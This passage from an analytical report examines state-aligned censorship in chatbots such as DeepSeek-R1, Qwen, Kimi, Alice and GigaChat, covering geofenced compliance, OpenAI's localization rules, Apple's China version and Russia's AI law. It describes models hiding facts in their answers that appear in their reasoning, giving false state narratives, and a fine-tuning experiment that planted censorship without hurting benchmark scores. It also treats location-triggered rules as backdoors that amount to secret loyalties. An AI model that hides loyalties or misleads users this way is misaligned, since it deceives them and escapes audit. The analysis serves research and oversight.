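In Chinese, the models were again much more likely to turn down requests to organize, but they did it differently. They deflected 23 percent of the political requests, against 2 percent in English, by redirecting users to official channels or by hedging so heavily that the answer was little help. The gap in refusals between China and foreign countries was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese. It widened when the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, but it remained smaller than in English. (They still regard their coding of the Chinese answers as preliminary.)

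An English speaker who asks for help with a petition in Shanghai is therefore likely to get a clear "no", while someone who asks in Chinese more often gets a vague answer and has to work out whether it is a refusal. The Chinese speaker is also more likely to live under the rules, and would benefit more from a clear warning.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

If a fact appears in a reasoning model's intermediate steps but not in its answer, a gap in the training data can't explain the omission. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 censored topics from China Digital Times as a social issue in China.

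Only 12 topics produced no answer; four returned an error message and eight came back blank. For 72 others, about 11 percent of the total, the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords even though the reasoning contained at least one. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Nord Stream leak and global warming, produced either result. Most of the off-topic answers came from prompts that criticized the government or its leaders or called for collective action.

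An answer that drops every keyword has usually changed the subject, and an attentive user will notice. Subtler omissions are harder to measure. To estimate what R1 would have answered without suppression, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's text with R1's actual answer. In the comparison for specific events, the word "transparency" appeared only in V3's version for 52 topics. On broader issues, R1 used words common in the *People's Daily*, such as "innovation" and "enhance", more often than V3 did.

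However, V3's text is a doubtful standard. V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt, so it may have assessed the reasoning instead of completing the answer. That could explain why words such as "comment", "objective" and "dimension" were among those most often missing from R1's answers. V3 is also a DeepSeek model with its own political training. The 72 off-topic answers are stronger evidence because they don't depend on V3.

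These cases don't prove that R1 lied, since the model doesn't necessarily believe what it writes in its intermediate steps. But they show that missing training data can't account for every failure to address a subject. DeepSeek's programming interface returned the reasoning along with the answer, so users who read both could catch these cases themselves. They can't do so if a company or app developer displays only the answer.

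### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has tested Chinese models for official narratives since 2025. Its first such evaluation, of DeepSeek, used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

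The latest published results from this test appear to be for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025. CAISI listed the Party's talking points for each question and measured how many the model's answers agreed with. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the first evaluation, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

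This score mainly measures framing, although CAISI presents it as a measure of censorship. A model that refused every question would presumably get an excellent score, because none of its responses would agree with the talking points. The test also comes from a government that competes with China, which is a reason to want the questions and scoring rules published in full. However, the difference between Chinese and English matches what Yang and colleagues found independently.

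CAISI has since given official narratives less prominence in its work. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They also noted that companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An American using such a product may therefore see no refusal or brand name that would make them suspicious.

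### Is a less visible method worse?

Yang and colleagues call a refusal "an honest signal". Users can see from it where the system's limits are, so they can ask differently or look elsewhere. When Qwen3.5 describes a detention facility as a training center, users get no sign that they should do either.

Some evidence suggests that visible censorship can send people elsewhere. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's 2014 block on Instagram in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Millions of users got software to evade the block, then joined other blocked sites, such as Twitter and Facebook. But they were protecting a habit they already had. A student with one homework question has much less reason to go to the trouble, and Roberts's other work shows that even small obstacles deter many people from looking for information.

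However, a partial answer can still give people useful information. Qwen's reply about press freedom included unjustified praise for the government, but also a real ranking that a user could look up. DeepSeek's apology contained no information about press freedom. Pan and Xu note that people who already know about a subject may ask mainly to test the chatbot, so a refusal does them little harm, while people who want to learn about the subject get no information.

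Suppose 100 students who have never heard of the 1989 crackdown ask a chatbot about it. If it refuses to answer, perhaps 30 look elsewhere and find out what happened, and the other 70 learn nothing. If it describes the protests but not the killings, all 100 learn that there were protests, but perhaps only 10 look further, and the other 90 believe that the protests ended peacefully. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over which response is better. The partial answer is better if refusals rarely send anyone elsewhere and the missing fact is a detail, but worse if that fact changes the meaning of everything else, as the killings do.

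The case for partial answers is therefore reasonable for some silent omissions. It is much weaker when state-aligned framing replaces the facts with a false account, because users then have to unlearn that account before they can learn what happened.

A chatbot could also share the facts it is allowed to share and say that it can't discuss the rest. Users would get a partial answer and know that it was incomplete, so the value of partial information doesn't justify hiding the gap. The Chinese government might well object to such a notice for the same reason that it doesn't publish a list of banned subjects, but that objection would support secrecy without showing that hiding the gap helps inform users.

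How a company carries out a rule affects how much the public knows about it, even when the rule is published. A user who knows the Interim Measures and gets a refusal about Xinjiang can guess that the two are connected. If the company instead trains its model to call the camps schools, the law is still public, but the user no longer has a refusal to suggest that it affected the answer.

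## Behavior that depends on the user's country

An AI company that operates in several countries has to decide which users a government's rule will affect. In geofenced compliance, the company applies the rule only to users in the country that made it. A chatbot might leave a fact out of its answers there and include it everywhere else. Alternatively, a model can behave the same way everywhere because its home state requires it, so a student in Brazil gets answers shaped by a law that has no force there.

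Geofencing seems fairer, since it doesn't impose a country's restrictions on people who have no say in its laws. But it also lets a company give two users in different countries different answers to the same question, and neither has any reason to suspect it.

### How a service decides where a user is

An operator has to infer a user's country from some signal. The most obvious one is the network address that a request comes from, which databases match to a country. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this by passing the traffic through a server elsewhere. The operator can also go by the country on the user's account, the country where a shop sold the device, or the language of the question. Or it can offer a separate national version of the model and apply the rule to whoever uses that version. Each method exempts some people to whom the rule applies and restricts others to whom it doesn't:

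| Signal | Who escapes the rule | Who gets it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A resident using a VPN server abroad | A foreigner whose employer routes traffic through the country |
| Account country | A resident with a foreign account | An emigrant who never updated the account |
| Device | A resident with an imported phone | A buyer who has since moved abroad |
| Language | A resident who writes in a foreign language | Someone in another country who speaks the same language |
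| National version | A resident who gets access to the global version | A person abroad whose school or employer supplies the national version |

Several of these failures occurred when Apple withheld its AI features, Apple Intelligence, from the European Union and mainland China. According to heise's *Apple devices from China*, people in the EU could soon get around the block by logging in with an American App Store account. For China, Apple relied mainly on the hardware. 9to5Mac reported that people who had bought a device there couldn't turn the features on even in another country. For devices bought elsewhere, Apple withheld the features only if the user was in mainland China and had an account registered there.

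*Apple Intelligence on Devices Purchased in China, Used Abroad* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, describes a MacBook that still lacked Apple Intelligence features after its user moved from China to Singapore and changed the region in both the system and account settings. In *Apple Intelligence Region Issue* (2024), another user reported that the features had worked in China through a VPN but stopped working after the user returned home to the United States. The opposite error happened on March 30, 2026, when the features briefly appeared in China before their official launch there (AppleInsider, 2026).

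These people noticed the errors because a feature was missing or had suddenly appeared. If an operator used the same signals to decide which facts a chatbot may mention, an emigrant could get the censored answers for years without realizing it. Testers could also mistake ordinary differences between languages for geofencing, because models often answer differently in different languages without it.

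### OpenAI's rules for localized versions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) set out how far the company will adapt its models to a country's language, laws and customs. At the time, OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that followed the local curriculum, and was exploring pilots with other governments.

Some of the limits on OpenAI's models apply in every country. For example, the company won't allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or allow anyone to use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. These limits still allow a chatbot to be quite reticent about a government.

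The stricter promises cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". People must still have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

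Suppose a court bans reporting on a minister's trial. ChatGPT could leave the trial out of its answers in that country, but each affected answer would have to include a notice that details of a criminal case were left out because of a court order. The user would learn that a rule exists, roughly what it covers and that it affected this answer. China's Interim Measures do not require such a notice.

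The promise about facts and the promise about notices partly conflict. An answer that describes a protest but omits the killings at the end has changed the balance of facts, even if the omission is labeled. OpenAI presumably means that it won't alter facts to suit a government's preferences, but will omit some if a law requires it and tell users that it has done so. On that reading, ChatGPT could never present a government's false account as fact. The policy doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if the law also banned the notice. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or stop offering the product in that country.

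### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

Soon after these promises, a press report described a project that might conflict with them, a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies. One source said that it should reflect the monarchy's political line. This is weak evidence, because a single source may know what a customer wants without knowing what the company has agreed to.

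OpenAI would break its own rule about facts if it offered the public a version of ChatGPT that followed a government's "political line", unless that phrase meant only a respectful tone. If only officials used the version, the stricter promises might not apply, because a system for a ministry isn't a consumer product. Only the general limits would clearly still apply, and it is hard to tell whether a chatbot that gives civil servants a flattering account of their rulers would count as manipulation.

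OpenAI's announcements since then have been more mundane. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes agreements the company signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. One pilot, already running on food imports, helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The computing takes place in data centers inside the country. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.

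These systems don't need to follow a political line. Their existence also doesn't show whether OpenAI ever built the reported version. Officials could be using it privately, or it may only have been requested.

One of the agreements exposes a gap in the policy. Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, and the two companies will build products together for large organizations. If Inception42 supplied a homework assistant to schools, OpenAI's promise to mark omissions might not cover the pupils, because OpenAI would not be providing the assistant directly to consumers. Pupils could be using the same model as ChatGPT users without being told when something was omitted.

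There is also little evidence that the notices appear in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a content moderation page updated in July 2026, says the company may block certain search results and lists separate appeals for users in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. The page doesn't mention notices inside answers. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT lacks them, since most of the page concerns how OpenAI polices its users, and laws may so far have required the company to remove very little. But a user who never sees a notice can't tell whether ChatGPT has removed nothing or removed something without marking it. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how many notices it shows, by country and law.

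### DeepSeek-R1 and the export of rules in weights

Unlike a geofenced service, DeepSeek's R1 doesn't limit its censorship to particular countries. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the model censors its answers even when people run it on their own machines, where DeepSeek's website filters don't apply.

The researchers wanted questions that R1 censors and other models don't. They drew up 96 sensitive categories from nearly 2,000 deleted articles archived by China Digital Times, collected questions about them from Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write more. They threw out any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 questions in English. Because of this selection, the number doesn't show how often R1 censors ordinary questions about China.

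R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of the questions. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories.

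When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 questions, R1 also censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The English figure is 100 percent by design, so it can't show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese. A user in Seoul who runs R1 on a home computer is not subject to China's content rules but still gets most of these stock answers.

#### Where the censorship came from

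DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of the same questions. Much of R1's censorship therefore seems to come from later training, as the comparison with R1-Zero also suggested. This makes it more likely that someone at DeepSeek chose that behavior.

The behavior doesn't automatically pass from one model to another. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples, and these censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions. But it is easy to pass the behavior on deliberately. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a company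 that checked only those scores before adopting the model would have missed the change.

#### Why a national rule travels

Chinese law doesn't clearly require DeepSeek to censor users abroad. The Interim Measures cover the mainland public, so a developer could in principle train one version for the mainland and release another to the world, but it would have to maintain two models. The Measures and the 2025 standard also push developers to change the weights instead of relying on filters alone. Once a company has trained a model to meet the mainland requirements, releasing the same weights abroad is the cheapest option. DeepSeek or the government may also have wanted foreigners to get the official account, but the test results can't show whether the motive was this or saving money.

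The motive makes little difference to a user abroad, who gets the official answer without a notice either way. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to give such answers and the operator abroad doesn't disclose it, then on the inclusive view R1 has a secret loyalty to the Chinese government, at least with respect to that user.

### Apple's version for China

Apple's approach is more territorial. The Cyberspace Administration of China added Apple's AI service to its list of approved providers in July 2026, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026). TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reports that developers in mainland China began testing the service on November 4 and that Apple plans to release it to the public in December. The service uses Apple's own models alongside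 Alibaba's Qwen, which supports more detailed answers, text generation and image understanding. The two companies' models have separate filing numbers, according to 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026).

The Chinese rules also apply to Apple's own models. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025), citing Bloomberg, describes a system that Alibaba was building to analyze and modify Apple's models on the device, with built-in censorship and filtering. Code from a test version of Apple's iPhone software is consistent with that account. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) describes a required "security mechanism" from an unnamed local company, which the device downloads and updates automatically. According to the code, users' requests will stay on the device and go to neither Apple nor that company.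 The mechanism closely resembles the keyword checks that the Chinese standard requires for models on phones. An automatic update could therefore quickly change what the assistant will discuss.

Apple must also let the government approve ongoing updates to the models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Users can learn some of this from the privacy text in the test version, which explains that the service follows domestic rules and that a local partner supplies the security mechanism, as 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认：国行AI功能要上线了！iPhone 15 Pro及以上都能用* (2026) reports. If the mechanism is a political filter, "security mechanism" is a poor description, because most people would take it to mean protection against hackers.

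Siri also asks permission before it hands a question to Qwen. When testers in 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026) requested a plan for a four-day trip to the Jiuzhaigou valley, Siri asked whether it could use Qwen, and dropped the request if the user declined. The prompt lets users know whose model will answer, but nothing in the test suggests that it mentions restrictions on the answer. A travel plan is unlikely to trigger any restrictions, so the test doesn't show how the assistant handles politics.

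Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the Chinese requirements would apply only to devices bought in China, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. If Apple follows this rule, a graduate who buys a phone in Shanghai and moves to Toronto will still have the filter, while an American tourist who brings a phone from home to Shanghai won't. 极果 pointed out that when Apple announced the launch, it didn't say whether the features would work on devices bought abroad or with accounts from other regions.

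### Is a local rule with a notice ordinary compliance?

A company could argue that it is simply complying with the law when it follows a state mandate only within that state's territory and notifies users. A newspaper follows German law in its German edition and American law in New York, and nobody calls it secretly loyal to either government. The company could say that a chatbot should be judged the same way if it follows local law and marks what it leaves out.

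German law on Holocaust denial is a good case for this argument. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes people who publicly deny or play down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and research. American law protects most such speech. A chatbot that gives an accurate history of the Holocaust complies in both countries, so a geofence would matter only for requests to write something like a denial pamphlet. The chatbot could refuse these in Germany and cite Section 130. Users there would lose access to a false text but not to any facts. The law also protects victims and their descendants rather than politicians in office.

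The argument is less convincing for a law against describing banned protests. If a chatbot applies the law only inside the country and marks each omission, any loyalty is disclosed. But users still don't find out what happened at a march, the organizers can't reach them through the chatbot, and the president benefits.

Whether users are deceived depends mostly on whether they are notified. If DeepSeek applied Chinese rules worldwide but clearly marked every affected answer, foreign users would be annoyed but not deceived. A geofenced rule without a notice can deceive a whole population, and it is harder to discover because foreign reporters and researchers get the ordinary answers, while people inside the country have nothing to compare theirs with. By contrast, anyone in the world can download R1 and find its stock answers.

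Applying a government's rules only to users in its territory answers one complaint, that a government has no right to decide what foreigners may read. How well it does so depends on the signal used to locate users. Criminal law mostly depends on where people are, so the network address is the closest match. Account and device settings follow people when they leave, so someone who emigrated to escape a government's rules may remain subject to them.

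If a notice named the country as well as the law, the graduate in Toronto would see that the phone was still applying Chinese rules and could complain to Apple or switch to another service. A visitor to Abu Dhabi who saw such a notice could ask the question again at home. Without one, both would have to compare answers from different countries, which few people would think of doing.

### Location as a trigger

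A geofenced rule looks much like a backdoor with the user's country as its trigger. An auditor in California could ask thousands of political questions and never trigger it. To find it, the auditor would have to send the same questions through connections, accounts and devices from each country, and repeat each question several times because answers also vary by chance.

People who plant backdoors hide both the trigger and the response. OpenAI's policy would reveal both, because ChatGPT would show the notice whenever a local law had changed its answer. If a company hides a geofenced rule that protects a government, the rule is as hard for users to detect as a backdoor, even if the company calls it legal compliance, and it can amount to a secret loyalty.

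If the company trained the model itself to react to a country, instead of using a filter or a system prompt, every copy would contain the rule. It would be inactive in most places, but an operator elsewhere could activate it by naming that country in the system prompt.

A model trained in this way might not need to be told the user's country. It could guess from street names, prices or dialect, and a VPN would not prevent that. A rule intended for residents could then affect exiles who still write as people in their home country do. Liu and colleagues recorded Kimi giving different answers about petitions in Canadian and Chinese cities, which shows that such small cues can be enough to change a response. Kimi was responding to the place in the request, which need not be where the user is. But people who want help with a petition usually live in the city it concerns, so a rule about places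 can work much like a rule about users.

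## State-aligned national assistants in Russia and elsewhere

A national assistant is a chatbot that a country builds, or favors over foreign products, partly so that it reflects the state's values. Apple, by contrast, adapts an American product to comply with Chinese rules. The best-known Russian national assistants are Alice, which the internet company Yandex runs on its YandexGPT models, and GigaChat, from the state-controlled savings bank Sber.

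A model can be aligned with a state because a law requires it, because the state owns or funds the developer, or because the developer fears speech laws that apply to everyone. These causes leave different evidence. People can read a law, and they can usually find out who owns a company, though not what the owner asked for. A developer acting out of fear may never have received an instruction, so there may be nothing to publish or leak. All three causes are plausible in Russia, and the timing of its new AI law helps to tell them apart.

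### From the March draft to the July law

In March 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft that tried to regulate the whole field of AI. According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, the draft would have banned users from bypassing a model's safeguards and made developers liable for illegal output they should have foreseen, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. "Sovereign" models would have needed fine-tuning to reinforce traditional values, including patriotism, a strong family and "the priority of the spiritual over the material".

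Lawyers, businesses and even government-related organizations heavily criticized the draft, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* by Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), who suspect that several interest groups wrote separate parts without consulting each other. The president's own council on civil legislation also objected, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June a much narrower bill had replaced the draft. It left copyright and responsibility for a model's output largely to later rules and made the labeling of AI content optional, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported. It also dropped a third category, "trusted" models, which would have faced the strictest requirements. The bill kept the clause on values, which companies had questioned, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes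 law regulating AI*. The lower house passed the bill in two days, and Putin signed it on July 26.

The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, which includes some that can run on a home computer. It creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national". For either one, the developer must be a Russian company with at least 50 percent Russian ownership. The model must process questions and store data in Russian-owned data centers in Russia, and it must conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A Russian developer must build all of a sovereign model, while a national model may contain foreign components under an open license.

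Meduza reports that an industry source told the news outlet RBC in June that Sber's model fits the sovereign category and Yandex's fits the national one. Kuteynikov and Popovets explain that Yandex would need the national category, which is looser, because it built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but on an architecture modeled on DeepSeek's. A model certified for Russian values may therefore have started as a model that a Chinese company trained under Chinese rules. Some of Qwen's praise for China could survive Yandex's further training, and Russian users would then get answers slanted by both the Chinese and Russian governments.

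#### What the status brings

Developers with either status qualify for state support and may train on publicly available copyrighted works without permission. They may also get a protected market, because the government can define cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the explanatory note mainly refers to state information systems, but they warn that the eventual list could be longer. Foreign models remain legal in all other cases.

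A developer that doesn't want the status can skip the values check, which BFM (2026), a Russian business news site, calls voluntary. BFM also notes that passing the check opens the way to state support and public procurement. A small company selling to private customers can realistically do without these, but that is much harder for the four leading developers, Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS, because they all depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill.

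Only the general and organizational provisions of Russia's first AI law took effect on September 1, 2026. The duties of sovereign and national developers begin on March 1, 2027, and lawmakers haven't yet set specific penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Systems that already use other models by that date can keep them until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia. So no chatbot has yet had to pass a values test under this law. Yandex and Sber may be preparing for one, but the refusals and official narratives testers have recorded so far need another explanation.

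### Who checks the values

The law doesn't specify who will judge a model's morals. CNews (2026) reported that in August 2026 officials and companies agreed to give the job to independent laboratories instead of a single appointed body. The laboratories would test a model's answers and try to bypass its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. The ministry was drafting the rules with the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical security and export controls. In October, Tatyana Matveeva, a Kremlin official in charge of communications technology, said the rules were still being prepared, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026).

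The draft rules that the broadcaster TV Rain (2026) found on a government website on November 30 name one examiner, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with its work paid for from the federal budget. A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access through the API. The institute would then give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other models as judges. The rules are due to take effect on March 1, 2027, but the government hasn't adopted them yet.

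According to TV Rain, the draft provides for publishing the test tasks, which Chinese companies and inspectors mostly keep private. It would let the institute update and publish them at most once a year, without guaranteeing a new set. As with the sample questions from China, the tasks alone wouldn't show which answers pass. If the institute also published the reference answers, anyone could read the state's position on each question.

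Russian officials are open about the purpose. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that models must fully conform to Russian law and traditional values, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* reports that in April, Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister at the ministry that drafted the law, called for censoring both questions and answers. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that on December 2, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly.

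Russians who follow the news know what the government wants from chatbots, but not which answers it has shaped. Providers will have to tell users who owns the rights to generated text, but sl.legal's summary lists no duty to label answers changed by political rules.

### What the Ghent study found

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University ran the broadest comparison that includes Russian models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, they asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and military figures. They asked in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported, and analyzed 156,486 replies. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of important facts "soft censorship", whether or not anyone intended it.

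Only 3.3 percent of all replies were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused at very high rates in Russian. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals repeated the same text for different people. This suggests a service filter, since a model that composes its own refusal usually varies the wording.

Omissions are harder to count because somebody has to decide what belongs in an answer. Noels and colleagues counted it as soft censorship when a model left out a fact, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80 percent of the models describing the same person had mentioned. YandexGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Baidu's Ernie all omitted more than most, but they also tended to write shorter answers. Most of the models compared were Western, so a fact could count as essential because Western models tend to mention it. Given these limitations,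 the omission results provide little evidence about any model's loyalty.

The paper concludes that censorship is mainly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. This describes the two Russian models well, since both the language and the subject of their refusals point to Russia. It fits the other models less well. DeepSeek and Qwen refused to discuss Chinese figures more often than others, but they refused most often in Arabic, and Ernie seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures at all. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, which few people would take as a sign of loyalty to the US government. A company has the most to lose from a political mistake in its main market, so caution can produce the same pattern as censorship on a government's behalf.

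### The war, Crimea and the president

The models in the Ghent study date from 2024. In January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, the Ukrainian founder of the Policy Genome project, published the results of a newer test. He asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica.

In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its seven answers. It blamed the war on Ukraine and the West, and described the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, as staged. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin narratives in two of its seven Russian answers. The four American chatbots never did, but they sometimes treated settled facts as matters of perspective.

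Samokhodskyi belongs to one side of the war, had EU funding, and chose questions on which Russia spreads false stories. None of this makes Alice's answers more accurate. But seven questions are very few, and the 86 percent in his article rests on six replies. His conclusions also go further than his method. His *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* states that the test doesn't aim to prove intent or causes, but the headline of *I tested Russia's AI*, his opinion article for the Kyiv Independent, says Alice was "trained to lie".

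His best piece of evidence, however, shows concealment rather than training a model to lie. When he asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it correctly blamed Russian forces, then replaced its answer with a refusal a few seconds later. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) also describes the incident. The model could evidently give an accurate answer, and something that acted afterwards, probably a filter, removed it.

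The false answers in Russian are harder to trace. Yandex may have trained Alice to give them, or Alice may have drawn on Russian web pages, where contradicting the official account of the war is dangerous. *TildeOpen LLM* notes that public opposition to the war can bring a sentence of up to 15 years. Testing Alice's search function and its model separately could help distinguish between these explanations.

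The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, another Ukrainian source, reports instead that GigaChat and YandexGPT avoid questions about Crimea and Bucha by changing the subject or using neutral phrases. Differences in version, language or wording could explain why Samokhodskyi got such blunt answers from Alice.

RFE/RL (2025) reported that Alice wouldn't discuss President Vladimir Putin. Anna Ryzhova, who researches Russian propaganda and language models at the University of Passau, likewise told Meduza in December 2026 that both Alice and GigaChat refuse even innocent questions about him.

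In September 2026, a reporter for the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026) saw a leading Russian chatbot, which the paper didn't name, delete finished answers about particular people's political beliefs. When the reporter asked why, the chatbot gave a neutral reply that didn't address the question. The motive might be privacy, since Russian law treats political beliefs as sensitive personal data. A notice giving that reason would have explained the deletions.

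#### Filters more than weights

GigaChat's weights seem much less restricted than the service. LessWrong contributor iva quickly tested the downloadable GigaChat 3 on 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war. In Russian, the model refused three and showed a pro-Russian bias in three. In English, it refused two. When iva asked a version of Qwen3 equivalent questions about China, 19 of the 21 answers favored the Chinese Communist Party in each language. Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers, so these numbers are rough, but the gap between the two models is very wide.

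If the result holds up, the Russian approach differs from DeepSeek's. Copies of R1 keep its stock answers wherever they run, but people who run GigaChat at home may avoid most of what Sber imposes on its own users. T-invariant suggests a practical reason. The authorities constantly add people and organizations to their lists of "foreign agents" and "undesirable" groups, and updating a filter costs a company far less than retraining a model.

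T-invariant's example is *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel that the authorities have targeted in their campaign against what they call LGBT influence. When users ask about the book, Alice usually replies that it won't answer because it doesn't "really know enough about it". Its answers to indirect questions show that it has detailed information about the book.

### Fear, ownership or orders?

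Some Russian officials have complained about these refusals, which suggests that officials are not dictating them. In May 2024, Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda treats as a villain. The Moscow Times (2024) recalled his remark when the head of the president's human rights council made a similar complaint about chatbots and the war. A model built to spread the Kremlin's message would have condemned Bandera rather than avoided the question.

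Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, blocks prompts just as indiscriminately. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that its safeguards blocked 49 percent of prompts about the war, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none. The blocked prompts included some that called Russia's capture of Ukrainian cities a "liberation", the official term. Sber appears to be avoiding the whole subject so that it doesn't risk generating an illegal image.

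The Ghent researchers found high refusal rates in both GigaChat and YandexGPT, even though the state controls Sber, which makes GigaChat, and private investors own Yandex. This suggests that state ownership isn't the decisive factor. Laws that threaten every company are the likelier common cause, although Yandex isn't very independent either, since its owners needed the government's approval, which they received in 2024.

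One episode shows how quickly a state-owned developer can act. In August 2025, a pro-war blogger noticed that GigaChat, Sber's assistant, was recommending media that the authorities had labeled "foreign agents" or "undesirable". Once journalists took an interest, it began recommending only state-controlled outlets, according to *'Commitment to providing facts without bias'* (2025) by Meduza, one of the outlets it had originally recommended. Sber may have had a call from an official, or it may have only seen the headlines. Either way, someone apparently changed the recommendations deliberately, the change favored the government's own media, and a user who asked the next day would not have known about it. On the inclusive view of loyalty, that is enough for a secret loyalty on this one subject.

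The values test could leave users worse off. A scared company can now protect itself by having its model refuse to answer. If the institute marks refusals as failures, as the Chinese standard does for some questions, Yandex and Sber will need models that give fluent answers acceptable to the state. That would address some of Medvedev's complaints, but Russians would lose the refusals that now show them a subject is off limits.

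### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kazakhstan

Saudi Arabia's main national assistant has closer ties to the country's ruler than either Russian assistant has to Russia's. The state's data and AI authority developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic models, some of them based on Meta's Llama 2. In August 2025, the company Humain released Humain Chat, a chatbot that runs on ALLaM, and promoted it as fluent in Arabic dialects and knowledgeable about Islamic and regional culture. Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both.

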